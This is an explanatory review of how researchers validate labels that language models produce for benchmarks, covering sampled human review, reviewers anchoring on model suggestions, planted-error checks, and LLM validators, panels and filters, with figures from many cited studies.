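Even the model annotations the researchers accepted had only a 24% character overlap with the human ones. Ignoring the category raises this to 51%, so much of the mismatch comes from people and models giving the same passage different categories. The rest comes from people marking other passages, or none. A comparison with the human annotations would therefore have counted many valid model annotations as errors. The low overlap also suggests that the human annotators missed many real cases. The models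 surely missed some too, but checking only the annotations they made can't show how many.

Some annotations were rejected because the model had flagged rounded numbers as misleading, although the guideline explicitly accepts rounding in weather forecasts. Kasner and colleagues think clearer guidelines or more examples could fix errors like this. But when a model's output wrongly states that the data contains no wind speed measurements, the model has misread the data, and rewording the guidelines is unlikely to help.

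Kasner and colleagues drew the same number of annotations from every category, so rare categories count for more in the 49.5% than they would in a random sample, and the figure is not an estimate for all the annotations the models produced. Seven of them divided up the work and no annotation was judged twice, so there is no measure of how consistent they were. Comparisons between models are even less certain. Gemini 2.0 did best on the texts written from data, with 12 of 18 annotations correct, but the interval runs from 44% to 84%.

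### Which labels the result applies to

Checking a random sample of labels supports conclusions only about the set the sample came from. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to mark whether Llama-3.1-8B's answers were correct, and people agreed with 90.9% to 94.8% of the labels they checked on three test sets. GPT-4o mini also labelled Mistral-7B's answers, but people didn't check those labels, and the paper advises caution about them.

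In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), people labelled 900 texts from nine language models, and an LLM annotator agreed with them on 87.6%. Its mistakes depended on which model had written the text. On texts from OPT, an older model, most of its mistakes were labelling harmless texts as hate. On texts from GPT-4, all its mistakes were labelling texts as not hateful when people had marked them "not applicable". The agreement rate on one source of text is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

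In *User eXperience Perception Insights Dataset (UXPID)* (Kulyabin, Joosten and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 labelled 7,130 forum discussions about industrial products. Three experts assessed 32 of them before looking at the model's output, which was an important thing to get right. Across 20 fields per discussion, 73% of the 640 outputs matched exactly, 14% had minor disagreements and 13% were clearly wrong. Kulyabin and colleagues combine the first two into an adequate-agreement rate of 87%.

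Other parts of the design make it hard to apply that 87% to the full dataset. The researchers chose the 32 discussions to cover a range of features, not at random. The 640 outputs are also not 640 independent tests, since a discussion that confuses the model may cause errors in several fields at once. Most importantly, after each of three rounds the researchers revised the prompts and tested them on the same 32 discussions, so some of the improvement may be specific to those discussions. Checking a fresh sample after the last revision would have shown whether it was, with little extra work.

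Another gap in UXPID is that the experts judged labels on the original posts, while the published dataset contains versions that a model had rephrased to protect privacy. The researchers looked at a sample to confirm that the meaning had survived. The validity of the labels for the published posts therefore depends on how reliable that check was.

Kakkar and colleagues mention that people validated a subset of HarmThoughts, but the result they give for Claude's labels is a comparison of label distributions. This comparison can't detect labels swapped between sentences. It could also suggest a problem where none exists, because the human-labeled part comes from just 13 traces, which may not be typical of all 1,018. An acceptance rate for 200 fresh sentences would have been much more informative, and the review would probably have taken an afternoon.

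### Reporting only the labels that pass a threshold

Mei and colleagues used their check to decide which results to publish, rather than publishing one rate for everything. They had GPT-4o mini answer a long list of questions about how nearly 1,900 papers carried out human evaluation, such as whether the paper reports how much annotators were paid. They compared its answers with human ones on 125 papers, and reported its results only for questions where its accuracy was above 0.75. Their main findings come from 284 papers that people read in full.

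Checking each question separately is an improvement, because a good average can't hide poor accuracy on one question. But the threshold is weak for rare answers. Only 11% of the papers that people read mention an ethics review, so a model that always answered "no" would be about 89% accurate and pass easily. Requiring a minimum precision and recall for each answer would prevent this.

A sample of 125 is also small for applying a cutoff. A question with an observed accuracy of 75.2% passes, but its confidence interval runs from 67% to 82%. When many questions are near the cutoff, some will pass by chance.

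### What a report of the check has to state

Papers often omit basic information about validation. Of the 50 measurement tasks in *Validating LLMs in social science*, eight had no reported validation. Mei and colleagues found that 15% of the papers they read didn't give the sample size for their human evaluation and 23% didn't give the number of annotators. Only 9% reported a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval.

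Each weakness above points to something that readers need to know:

- **The sample:** its size, how the researchers drew it, which labels it could have included, and any weights they used.
- **The reviewers:** how many there were, what they knew about the subject, whether they saw the model's label first, how they settled disagreements and how often they agreed.
- **The results for each label:** counts of valid, invalid and undecidable labels, with intervals. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) recommends publishing the full table of model answers against human ones, so that readers can calculate any measure they want.
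- **The misses:** an estimate of recall, or a plain statement that nobody measured it.
- **Unusable answers:** how many times the model refused or gave a label outside the permitted set, and what the researchers did about it. In the Hatebench study, people resolved such answers by hand, so its 87.6% partly reflects their work.
- **Earlier use of the sample:** whether anyone had used the same items to write the prompt or revise the guideline.
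- **The invalid labels:** the reasons for rejecting them, and whether they are still in the dataset. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also asks for the overturn rate where people reviewed and changed labels.

The report must identify the annotator too. Imran and Zaman (2026), in *OLAF*, treat a language model as a measuring instrument and ask researchers to report its provider, exact version, settings and full prompt. They also suggest keeping 50 to 100 items that at least two experts have labelled with a kappa of 0.6 or more, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Whenever the model, prompt or settings change, researchers have the model label these items again and measure how much agreement has changed. Imran and Zaman have not yet tested this proposal, and a set this small will reveal only large changes, such as an update that badly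 damages the labels.

A few lines are enough to report such a check. They could read: "Two reviewers trained on the guideline judged a random sample of 200 of the 10,000 labels, with the model's labels visible, and accepted a label only if both found it valid. They accepted 184 (92%, 95% interval 87.4% to 95.0%). Of the 16 invalid labels, 11 broke the same exclusion rule. Nobody had used these items to develop the prompt, nobody measured recall, and all 16 invalid labels remain in the dataset."

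## Does seeing the model's label change what reviewers decide?

Anchoring makes reviewers accept a suggested label more often than they would have chosen it themselves. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974, after finding that even an uninformative number shifts people's estimates towards it. When reviewers may edit the labels, anchoring leaves more of the model's errors in the dataset. When they may only accept or reject, the dataset doesn't change, but the acceptance rate is too high. If the reviewers saw the model's labels first, an acceptance rate of 92% could result from accurate labels or from strong anchoring.

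### Two parsers and three reference sets

The classic experiment predates LLM annotators. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. For each word, a parser finds the word it depends on and names the relation between them. In "you need help", "help" depends on "need" as its object. The labelled attachment score is the percentage of words for which a parser gets both the word and the relation right.

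Builders of grammatical datasets had long saved time by having people correct a parser's output. Berzak and colleagues measured how this affects the labels, using 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. Their annotators were five students with two months of training and several months of practice. For each sentence, one student wrote an annotation from scratch and a second reviewed it. A third reviewed the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth reviewed the output of the RBG parser. Reviewers could change anything, had to approve every word's annotation, and didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the annotations they were reviewing.

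The result was three reference sets for the same sentences. The two parsers scored as follows:

| Reference set made by reviewing | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's annotation | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers tied on the human-based set, but each beat the other by an average of 3.9 points on the set made from its own output. A builder with only one of the parser-based sets would have concluded that the parser used to make that set was clearly better.

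Each parser also scored about 2.5 points higher on the set made from its rival's output than on the human-based set. The people who reviewed RBG's output never saw Turbo's, so Turbo's gain there must come from predictions the two parsers share. Using a different tool's suggestions therefore removes the advantage a tool gets from its own, but automatic tools in general still score higher than they should.

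The fifth student, who had not worked on the sentence, then ranked the competing versions without knowing their sources. Where the sets named different relations, these judges preferred the human-based version to the Turbo-based one 61.5% of the time and to the RBG-based one 57.7% of the time. The preference for the human version rose to about 80% when a reviewer had approved a relation that only one parser proposed, but was only 52% when both parsers had proposed the same relation. Reviewers had evidently approved many errors that only one parser made, while the predictions the parsers shared were often about as good as the human ones. The comparison somewhat favours the human-based set, because two people had worked on each of its sentences.

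The labels lost less accuracy than the scores did. If the judges were always right, the human-based set had about 100 more correct relations than the Turbo-based set, out of nearly 7,000 words. That is a difference of about 1.4 percentage points, whereas Turbo's score rose by 6.9 points.

### Crowd workers reviewing GPT-4's labels

LLM annotators often apply categories that leave more room for interpretation than grammar does, so a plausible suggestion is harder to reject. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. Their main dataset was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Workers could give each excerpt any of 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least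 three of them chose it.

A control group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw GPT-4's labels, but in different forms:

- a list headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- labels already highlighted in the answer form.

Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the form. GPT-4's labels were the same throughout, so a researcher who treated these figures as acceptance rates would judge the same labels very differently in each case.

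Seeing the same suggestions also makes reviewers agree with each other more. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% when they worked unaided to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A high kappa among reviewers who have all seen the model's answers is therefore weak evidence that their labels are correct.

The suggestions didn't save time. Workers without them spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt, while the groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions averaged 66 to 79 seconds. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the difference. Assisted workers felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested basic understanding.

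Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of majority labels as the reference and calculated GPT-4's F1:

| Label | F1 against unassisted labels | F1 against assisted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Mistrust or scepticism about vaccines | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
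| Mean of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The assisted column comes from workers who saw the plain list. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose about as much when workers reviewed its labels, from 0.44 to 0.79. Anyone who saw only the assisted column would think both models were good at this task and that people had confirmed it.

### Experts are not immune

Crowd workers may be easier to sway than subject experts. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned 20 topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's topics in view. Two experts labelled each interview, one unaided and one who saw GPT-4's topics.

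Agreement between the experts and GPT-4, measured as Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. GPT-4's precision, judged against the experts' labels, rose from 44% to 71%, and its recall from 58% to 80%. Unlike the crowd workers, the experts became much faster, going from an average of 96 words a minute to 225, but there were only three of them, and their individual gains ranged from 18% to 280%.

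All four experts in Choi and colleagues' study agreed more with GPT-4 when they could see its labels. That consistency is better evidence than the study's tiny p-value, which comes from a test that treats each paragraph as a separate piece of evidence even though only four people labeled them. One expert's kappa rose from 0.60 to 0.62 and another's from 0.29 to 0.84. With so much variation, four people are too few to predict how much a typical expert's agreement would change.

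An earlier stage of the same study suggests that anchoring also keeps reviewers from adding what the model missed. Two experts who started from GPT-4's list of 22 topics mostly merged or deleted its entries and ended with 12, while two experts who worked unaided ended with 27. The final list of 20, which all four agreed on, included five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely, among them policing and surveillance.

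### Could the reviewers be moving towards better labels?

One argument for assisted review is that people make mistakes too, and a good suggestion corrects them. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that seeing earlier scores can help human raters when their individual ratings are noisy.

Schroeder's experiment can't settle whether this happened. Annotators in a pilot had agreed only poorly to moderately, so the unassisted majority vote is a doubtful standard, and GPT-4's score of 0.47 may be too low. For example, the unassisted group assigned the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while the group that saw GPT-4's list assigned it to 19. Either the first group missed some real cases or GPT-4 used the label too freely. To find out, somebody would have to judge those excerpts against the codebook without knowing which group had chosen the label. Choi's study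 has the same limitation.

There is good evidence that a model's labels can be as good as human ones when judged blind. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five models apply a codebook of 72 labels to teachers' messages to an AI system. An expert then compared pairs of label sets without knowing who had produced them. The expert preferred one side in 515 comparisons between a person and a model, and chose the person's labels in 51.5% of them. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 won 58.8% of its comparisons with people, and GPT-4o won only 39.8%. The study used only one expert, so another might have preferred the human labels more often.

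Assisted review can also leave quality unchanged. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), four people annotated Czech sentences, partly from scratch and partly by correcting a parser. Their labelled attachment scores were 94.5 and 95.0 respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain, and working from scratch took about 1.7 times as long. The reference was fairly strong, because all four people annotated each text, two of them from scratch, and the people who wrote the guideline resolved every difference. These results are close to Berzak's, which showed only a small loss of quality. The Czech parser was probably also more accurate, which would leave fewer errors for annotators to approve.

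When researchers know the correct answers, they can measure both the benefit and the harm of a model's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a model's advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician's unaided answer was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. The physicians did better overall because the model's advice was right more often than wrong.

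Reviewers who defer to the model may produce a better dataset than they would alone, but their acceptance rate doesn't measure how often the model is wrong, which is what a validation study is supposed to find out. Suppose reviewers working alone would label 80% of items correctly, the model labels 90% correctly, and the reviewers accept every label it suggests. The dataset is more accurate than one the reviewers would have made alone. However, the acceptance rate is 100%, and it would still be 100% if the model were right only half the time.

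The jump from 40% to over 80% may not hold for every benchmark, because Schroeder and colleagues deliberately chose a task with several plausible answers. People are probably harder to sway when the guideline clearly settles the case. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI system's conclusions from the start, and others saw them only after recording their own. On findings that radiologists often dispute, those who saw the AI's conclusions from the start confirmed 73% of what it had flagged, while the others confirmed 64%. On the remaining findings, the difference was close to zero.

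A safety benchmark usually includes some labels that are mostly obvious, such as whether a trace refuses a request, and others that require judgement, such as whether a vague instruction counts as harmful content. A reviewer's approval of the model's label is weaker evidence that the label is valid when the item requires judgement.

### Labelling before looking

The simplest remedy is blind labelling, where the reviewer records a label before seeing the model's, so the model's label can't influence that first judgement. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) followed this order for a dataset about what a sentence reveals about its speaker, such as age or diet. Annotators judged the sentences first, and a senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements with a model to look for mistakes. The annotators' labels were still not fully independent, because GPT-4o had earlier helped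 to develop the guideline whose definitions they applied.

Recording an answer before seeing the model's label doesn't reliably protect a reviewer's final answer from its influence. In Fogliato's study, radiologists who answered first revised only about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. When the AI was wrong about a relatively clear finding, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for radiologists who hadn't answered first. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse, at 94% compared with 96%. These differences are small and come from a small study, but the extra step added no time on average.

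*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accept a suggestion. Crowd workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. On the questions it got wrong, the results were:

| Help given | Followed the wrong suggestion | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
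| Suggestion with an explanation | 64% | 8% |
| Suggestion designed to make people think first | 48% | 27% |

The remedy helped considerably, but people still did much worse on these questions than those who had seen no suggestion. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three such measures did not reduce the influence of the AI's recommendation.

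Validation studies should therefore keep the label each reviewer chose before seeing the model's, and report it separately. Suppose reviewers independently choose the model's label on 160 of 200 items, then see the model's labels for the other 40 and accept 24 of them. The report should give the agreement rate both before (80%) and after (92%) they saw the model's labels. The first figure may be too low, because a guideline can permit two labels for the same item, and the second may be too high because of anchoring. Someone who doesn't know which label came from the model can settle the 40 disputed items.

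The main objection to blind labelling is the extra time it takes. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* went back to showing the model's labels for that reason, after finding that annotators agreed with the model only slightly less when they labelled blind. But its first phase had only 40 texts, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its annotators also had no definitions of the labels to apply.

### Hiding the source, and what to show instead

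Hiding the source of a label is easy, but it does little to reduce anchoring. Berzak's reviewers didn't know where the annotations came from and still leaned towards them. In Schroeder's experiment, workers took up the suggestions at similar rates whether or not the list was marked "from AI", so seeing a label is enough to cause anchoring. Hiding the source does help when comparing human and model labels without prejudice for or against machines, as Liu's expert did.

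Showing reviewers the model's reasons can make them more likely to accept a wrong label. Among the physicians, those who judged that a cited source supported the model's answer kept their own correct answer only 35% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 92% when they saw no such support. Part of that gap may arise because people already persuaded by an answer are more likely to say that its source supports it. *AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. A short quotation from a trace may be easy enough to check, but a paragraph of argument probably takes too much effort.

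Another option is to show two conflicting labels so that the reviewer has to choose, as *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) does for historical documents. This can't help where both models make the same mistake, because their labels don't conflict. In a related approach, Berzak and colleagues suggest that people review the annotations on which several tools agree and do the rest from scratch. This saves time, and their judges' preferences support it for grammar. It is riskier where models share a tendency, as Cohn's three models did when they diagnosed pupils' mistakes.

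### Measuring the pull

Builders who have to show reviewers the model's labels can mix in some that are known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), which tests an AI judge of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. No group worked unaided, so some of the missed errors may just have been hard to see. The cause hardly matters for a validation study, because any invalid label that passes review raises the acceptance rate.

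With these figures, a dataset with 90% valid labels would have an acceptance rate of about 87%, and one with 70% valid labels would have a rate of about 80%. The acceptance rate barely distinguishes a good dataset from a poor one. Builders can reverse the calculation:

v = (r − m) / (1 − f − m)

Here v is the true share of valid labels, r is the acceptance rate, m is the share of planted errors that reviewers accepted, and f is the share of valid labels that they rejected. With m = 0.56 and f = 0.10, the divisor is only 0.34, so an error of one percentage point in r causes an error of about three points in v. The catch rate (1 − m) is also uncertain. If reviewers catch 22 of 50 planted errors, its 95% interval runs from 31% to 58%.

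The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. EduPanel's experts caught 55% of errors four points off on the rating scale but only 29% of those two points off. In HarmThoughts, a good planted error would be the label Risk Acknowledgement on a disclaimer that introduces harmful instructions. A randomly chosen label would be too easy to reject and would make reviewers look more careful than they are. Builders also have to remove the planted labels before releasing the dataset.

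The other way is to use an unassisted control sample, as Schroeder and Choi did to detect anchoring. A builder randomly assigns some items to reviewers who see the model's label and the rest to reviewers who don't. If reviewers accept 92 of 100 labels they can see but choose the model's label on only 80 of another 100 items when they can't see it, the gap is 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 21.

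Some of that gap may be legitimate, because a reviewer can properly accept a label they wouldn't have chosen first. Berzak's design separates the two explanations. The builder shows one group of reviewers the first model's label for an item and shows another group a different model's label for the same item. If each group accepts the label it saw, but the guideline permits only one of those labels, at least one group has approved a label that violates the guideline.

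## Can other language models check the labels?

Reviewing labels by hand takes time, so many benchmark builders ask other language models to do some of the checking. They do this in three ways:

- A **validator** is a model that accepts or rejects each label.
- A **panel** is a group of models that all label each item, and the label most of them choose becomes the reference label.
- A **filter** is one or more models that pick out suspicious labels for people to inspect.

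The evidence supports using other language models as filters, as long as people make the final decision. If a validator model accepts a label or a panel of models agrees on it, that is weak evidence that the label is valid, unless the benchmark's builder has tested the models against human labels on the same task.

### Validators accept too readily

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how well 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, can tell valid comments from invalid ones. Language models had written the comments to help high-school students fix 366 faulty Python programs. Human experts had judged all the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, for example because they suggested a wrong fix or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. A model that checks annotation labels has the same job.

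Most of the validators accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. All 14 validators missed the same 26% of the invalid comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid comments, more than any other validator, but it also failed to accept about 16% of the valid ones.

A validator like this can look accurate while missing most of the invalid labels. Suppose that 800 of a dataset's 10,000 labels are invalid, and that the validator accepts 96% of the valid labels and rejects 25% of the invalid ones. It judges about 90% of the labels correctly, but a validator that accepted everything would judge 92% correctly. If the builder deletes the 568 labels it rejects, the dataset will lose 368 valid labels and still contain 600 invalid ones.

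Jain and colleagues didn't isolate the cause of this leniency, but it has some likely explanations. A validator accepts a comment unless it finds a specific flaw, and finding one here meant working out what the student intended and what the code did. A comment written by one model will also tend to look plausible to another model trained on similar text. The prompt may have contributed too, because its worked example showed a comment judged valid.

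Newer models may be better validators, but an acceptance rate alone can't show it. *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that links phrases in car adverts to the manufacturer's list of features for that car. Gemini 3.6 Flash made many of the links, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra each checked 1,445 of them. Claude rejected 1.5% and GPT rejected 2.3%. The two models had 17 rejections in common, and all 17 of those links were wrong, such as one from "Speed Limiter" to cruise control.

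So a link that both models reject is very likely wrong, but the other 98% aren't necessarily right. On a separate set of adverts, only 77% of Gemini's labels matched the human ones, though some of those mismatches were probably human mistakes. Nobody checked for links that Gemini had missed.

### Do models reject what people reject?

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, compared language-model validators with human ones, then measured how replacing people with models changes a benchmark's results. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, and the benchmark's builder labels one of them acceptable. A tested model gets the pair right if it gives that sentence the higher probability. The label is doubtful if native speakers prefer the other sentence.

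Tang and Qu used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 crowd workers, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, judged by 12 native speakers. In 19 of the English pairs and 112 of the French pairs, no more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence. These pairs are called "rejected" here, although some may reflect differences of dialect rather than wrong labels.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna checked every pair in two ways. In one, they chose the better sentence, as the people had done. In the other, they rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and Tang and Qu counted the pair as flagged if the intended sentence didn't get the higher rating. They scored the models and small groups of people against the remaining human judges. These are the English results:

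| Who checked the pairs | Agreement with the human majority | Share of rejected pairs caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Five people, by majority | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| One model, choosing a sentence | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% | 21–36% |
| Three models, by majority | 94.9% | 11% | 29% |
| One model, rating each sentence | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% | 9–19% |

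When the models chose a sentence, they agreed with the human majority more often than a group of five people did, but they caught far fewer of the rejected pairs than one person did. They nearly always chose the sentence the builder had intended, which produces high agreement but identifies few wrong labels. When the models rated the sentences separately, they caught about as many rejected pairs as one person did, but they also raised many false alarms.

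These percentages are rough because there were only 19 rejected pairs in English. The gap was smaller in French, where models choosing a sentence caught 38% to 46% of the rejected pairs and one person caught 50%. No model matched a group of three people on F1 in either language, although in English the difference could be due to chance.

### How the substitution changes the benchmark

Tang and Qu then tested ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on the same pairs. They used Gemini's ratings, which had the best F1 in English, as the main validator. Among the pairs that people supported, the models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those Gemini had flagged than on the rest.

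In one French pair, for example, the sentences differ only in whether they call oils, acrylics and watercolours a painter's "matériaux" or "médiums". The builder intended "matériaux", and 92% of the native speakers agreed. All three validators flagged the pair under both methods, and only two of the ten tested models preferred the intended sentence. This is probably because validators and tested models learn similar preferences from similar text, but the study is correlational and can't confirm this.

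Deleting the flagged pairs raised the tested models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs left it unchanged. In French, the validator flagged 426 pairs. People had rejected only 85 of these, along with 27 that the validator missed. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, so a builder who relied on this validator would still know which model was best, but would overestimate how well they had all mastered the grammar.

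Models also find the pairs that people flag harder, so not all of this gap is bias towards models. In a further comparison, the gap was 13.7 points for pairs flagged by one person, 21.7 for pairs flagged by a majority of three, and 19.5 using Gemini's ratings. It is therefore better to compare a benchmark filtered by a model with one filtered by people. In French, every tested model scored higher on the model-filtered version, by 3.4 points on average. In English, the average score was the same on both versions.

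Tang and Qu repeated the test on 756 Dutch pairs, with the method fixed in advance. The flagged pairs were again harder, by 13.4 points, but the model-filtered and human-filtered versions again gave almost the same average. There is good evidence from three languages that validators tend to flag valid items that are hard for models, but only the French results are evidence that validators inflate scores more than human reviewers would.

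### Why a panel's agreement is weak evidence

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of models instead of a single validator to label a safety benchmark of 51,000 items in 13 language settings. Each item is a request or response that may break a rule taken from regional AI laws and policies. Five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, judged whether each item was safe, given the rule. An item stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of the five models gave it the same label.

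This method would work very well if the models made their mistakes independently. Suppose there are two possible labels and each model is wrong 10% of the time. With independent mistakes, only about 1 in 2,000 of the surviving labels would be wrong. If all five models shared half of their mistakes, each would still be wrong 10% of the time, but about 5% of the surviving labels would be wrong, roughly 100 times as many. The panel would also agree on 98% of the items instead of 92%, so its labels would look more reliable even though many more of them were wrong.

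Jain's results suggest that models share many of their mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid comments. If each of the other 13 validators had caught just 15%, independently of the rest, about 6% of the invalid comments would have escaped all 14, but 26% did.

Changing the voting rule helps only a little. By majority vote, Jain's validators caught 19% of the invalid comments. When four votes were enough to reject a comment, they caught 31% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. But Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

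Zhao and colleagues checked BabelSafe's labels against human judgments. For each language, ten annotators judged 20 items from each of four types of data, and they agreed with the panel's labels 81.6% of the time on average. Very different patterns of agreement could produce this average. If eight of the ten annotators accepted the label on nearly every item, the labels would mostly match the majority view. If all ten accepted it on 82% of the items and rejected it on the rest, nearly a fifth of the labels would be wrong. The share of items on which most annotators rejected the panel's label would be much more informative.

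The check also covered only items that had passed the vote. Models are most likely to disagree on borderline cases, so discarding these probably makes the benchmark easier, much as deleting flagged pairs did for Tang and Qu. The panel wasn't fully independent of the material either. GPT-5 had extracted the rules and rewritten 1,000 of the responses before it helped to label them, and models can favour text from their own family.

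### When a model screens the human annotators

Ventirozos and colleagues also used Gemini to check their human annotators. They had planned to remove only annotators who agreed poorly with both the model and other annotators. Few annotators had worked on the same items, and nobody met both conditions. The researchers then removed two annotators based only on their poor agreement with the model, and replaced their 30 records with the model's labels. Kappa between the human annotators and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693, while agreement among the human annotators stayed the same.

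The removals were probably justified, because the researchers read all 30 records and found that both annotators had misunderstood the task. One record linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel. But the rise in kappa is not evidence of better labels, because removing people who disagree with a model raises agreement whether or not the model is right. The rise was tiny here, but a builder who did this on a larger scale could make almost any model look reliable. Researchers should therefore calculate agreement before any such screening.

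### Filters find real errors

A filter's mistakes do less damage, because a person checks each flagged label before anyone acts on it. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used models as a filter on four datasets from TRUE, a benchmark that tests whether generated text is consistent with its source. Four models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, labelled 160 items from each dataset using several prompts, and the researchers averaged the models' answers. Two experts then labelled every item on which the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either label.

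The experts found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels, depending on the dataset. In one case, the source called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee in 2016, but "She is the nominee in 2016" was wrongly labeled inconsistent with it. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the original labels they disagreed with were wrong, so their confidence was a useful guide to which labels to check first. On the dataset with the lowest error rate, though, the original label was right in about 72% of all disagreements, so automatically adopting the models' labels would have introduced more errors than it fixed.

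Correcting the labels changed the measured performance of the models considerably:

| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels | Rank among nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% | 83% | 3rd → 1st |
| PaLM 2 | 71% | 81% | 6th → 3rd |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 83% | 4th → 4th |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 76% | 73% | 2nd → 8th |

The ranks use another measure, ROC AUC, which is how well a model's scores separate the two labels. DeBERTa-v3 is a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on other items with the uncorrected labels.

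These gains are probably inflated, because the experts reread only the disagreements and so didn't correct any mistakes the models shared with the original annotators. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were also among the models used to pick the items for review. GPT-4o wasn't, but it gained almost as much, which suggests that errors in the original labels had made the models look less accurate than they were.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. It examines two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements such as "every dog is an animal". GPT-4 had generated the MALLS dataset. Two reviewers checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, without seeing the output of the models they would later test. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items. The FOLIO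 figure is high partly because some items are whole stories of about six sentences, which count as wrong if any part is.

With the corrected formulas, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 51% to 74% on FOLIO and from 66% to 86% on MALLS. Two other models gained between 11 and 19 points. The reviewers had also corrected the lists of symbols that the models had to use, so some of the gain may come from clearer instructions.

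### How much reading does a filter save?

Brunello and colleagues then simulated a way to repair the datasets with less human review. Gemma classified each formula as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposed replacements for the incorrect and uncertain ones. A simulated reviewer who never makes mistakes read the uncertain cases first, then those classified as incorrect, and finally the rest. To make 90% of the formulas correct, the reviewer had to read about 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS. Without Gemma's replacements and reading in random order, the reviewer would have had to read 76% of either dataset.

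The reviewer's work can't explain most of the improvement on MALLS. Only 58% of its formulas were correct at the start, and correcting 5% of the items adds at most 5 percentage points. At least 27 points must therefore have come from Gemma's replacements, most of which the reviewer had not read. The model is then editing the dataset, which can introduce errors. When the researchers ran the same procedure on 213 formulas that were already correct, up to 5% became wrong.

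Still, Gemma 4 was a far better judge than Jain's validators. It accepted about half of the formulas in each dataset, and over 97% of those were correct. Gemma is a newer model, and whether a formula matches a sentence is a more exact question than whether a comment gives a student valid advice. Brunello and colleagues recommend testing the filter on a small human-checked sample before using it on a new dataset.

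Researchers can also use disagreement between models to decide how much human attention an item gets. For *AudioProcessBench*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus mark the wrong steps in reasoning traces about audio recordings. When the two models disagreed slightly, two people labelled the whole trace and a third settled any differences. When the models disagreed a lot, the researchers first discarded poor-quality traces. When the models agreed completely, people checked only a random sample of 200 traces.

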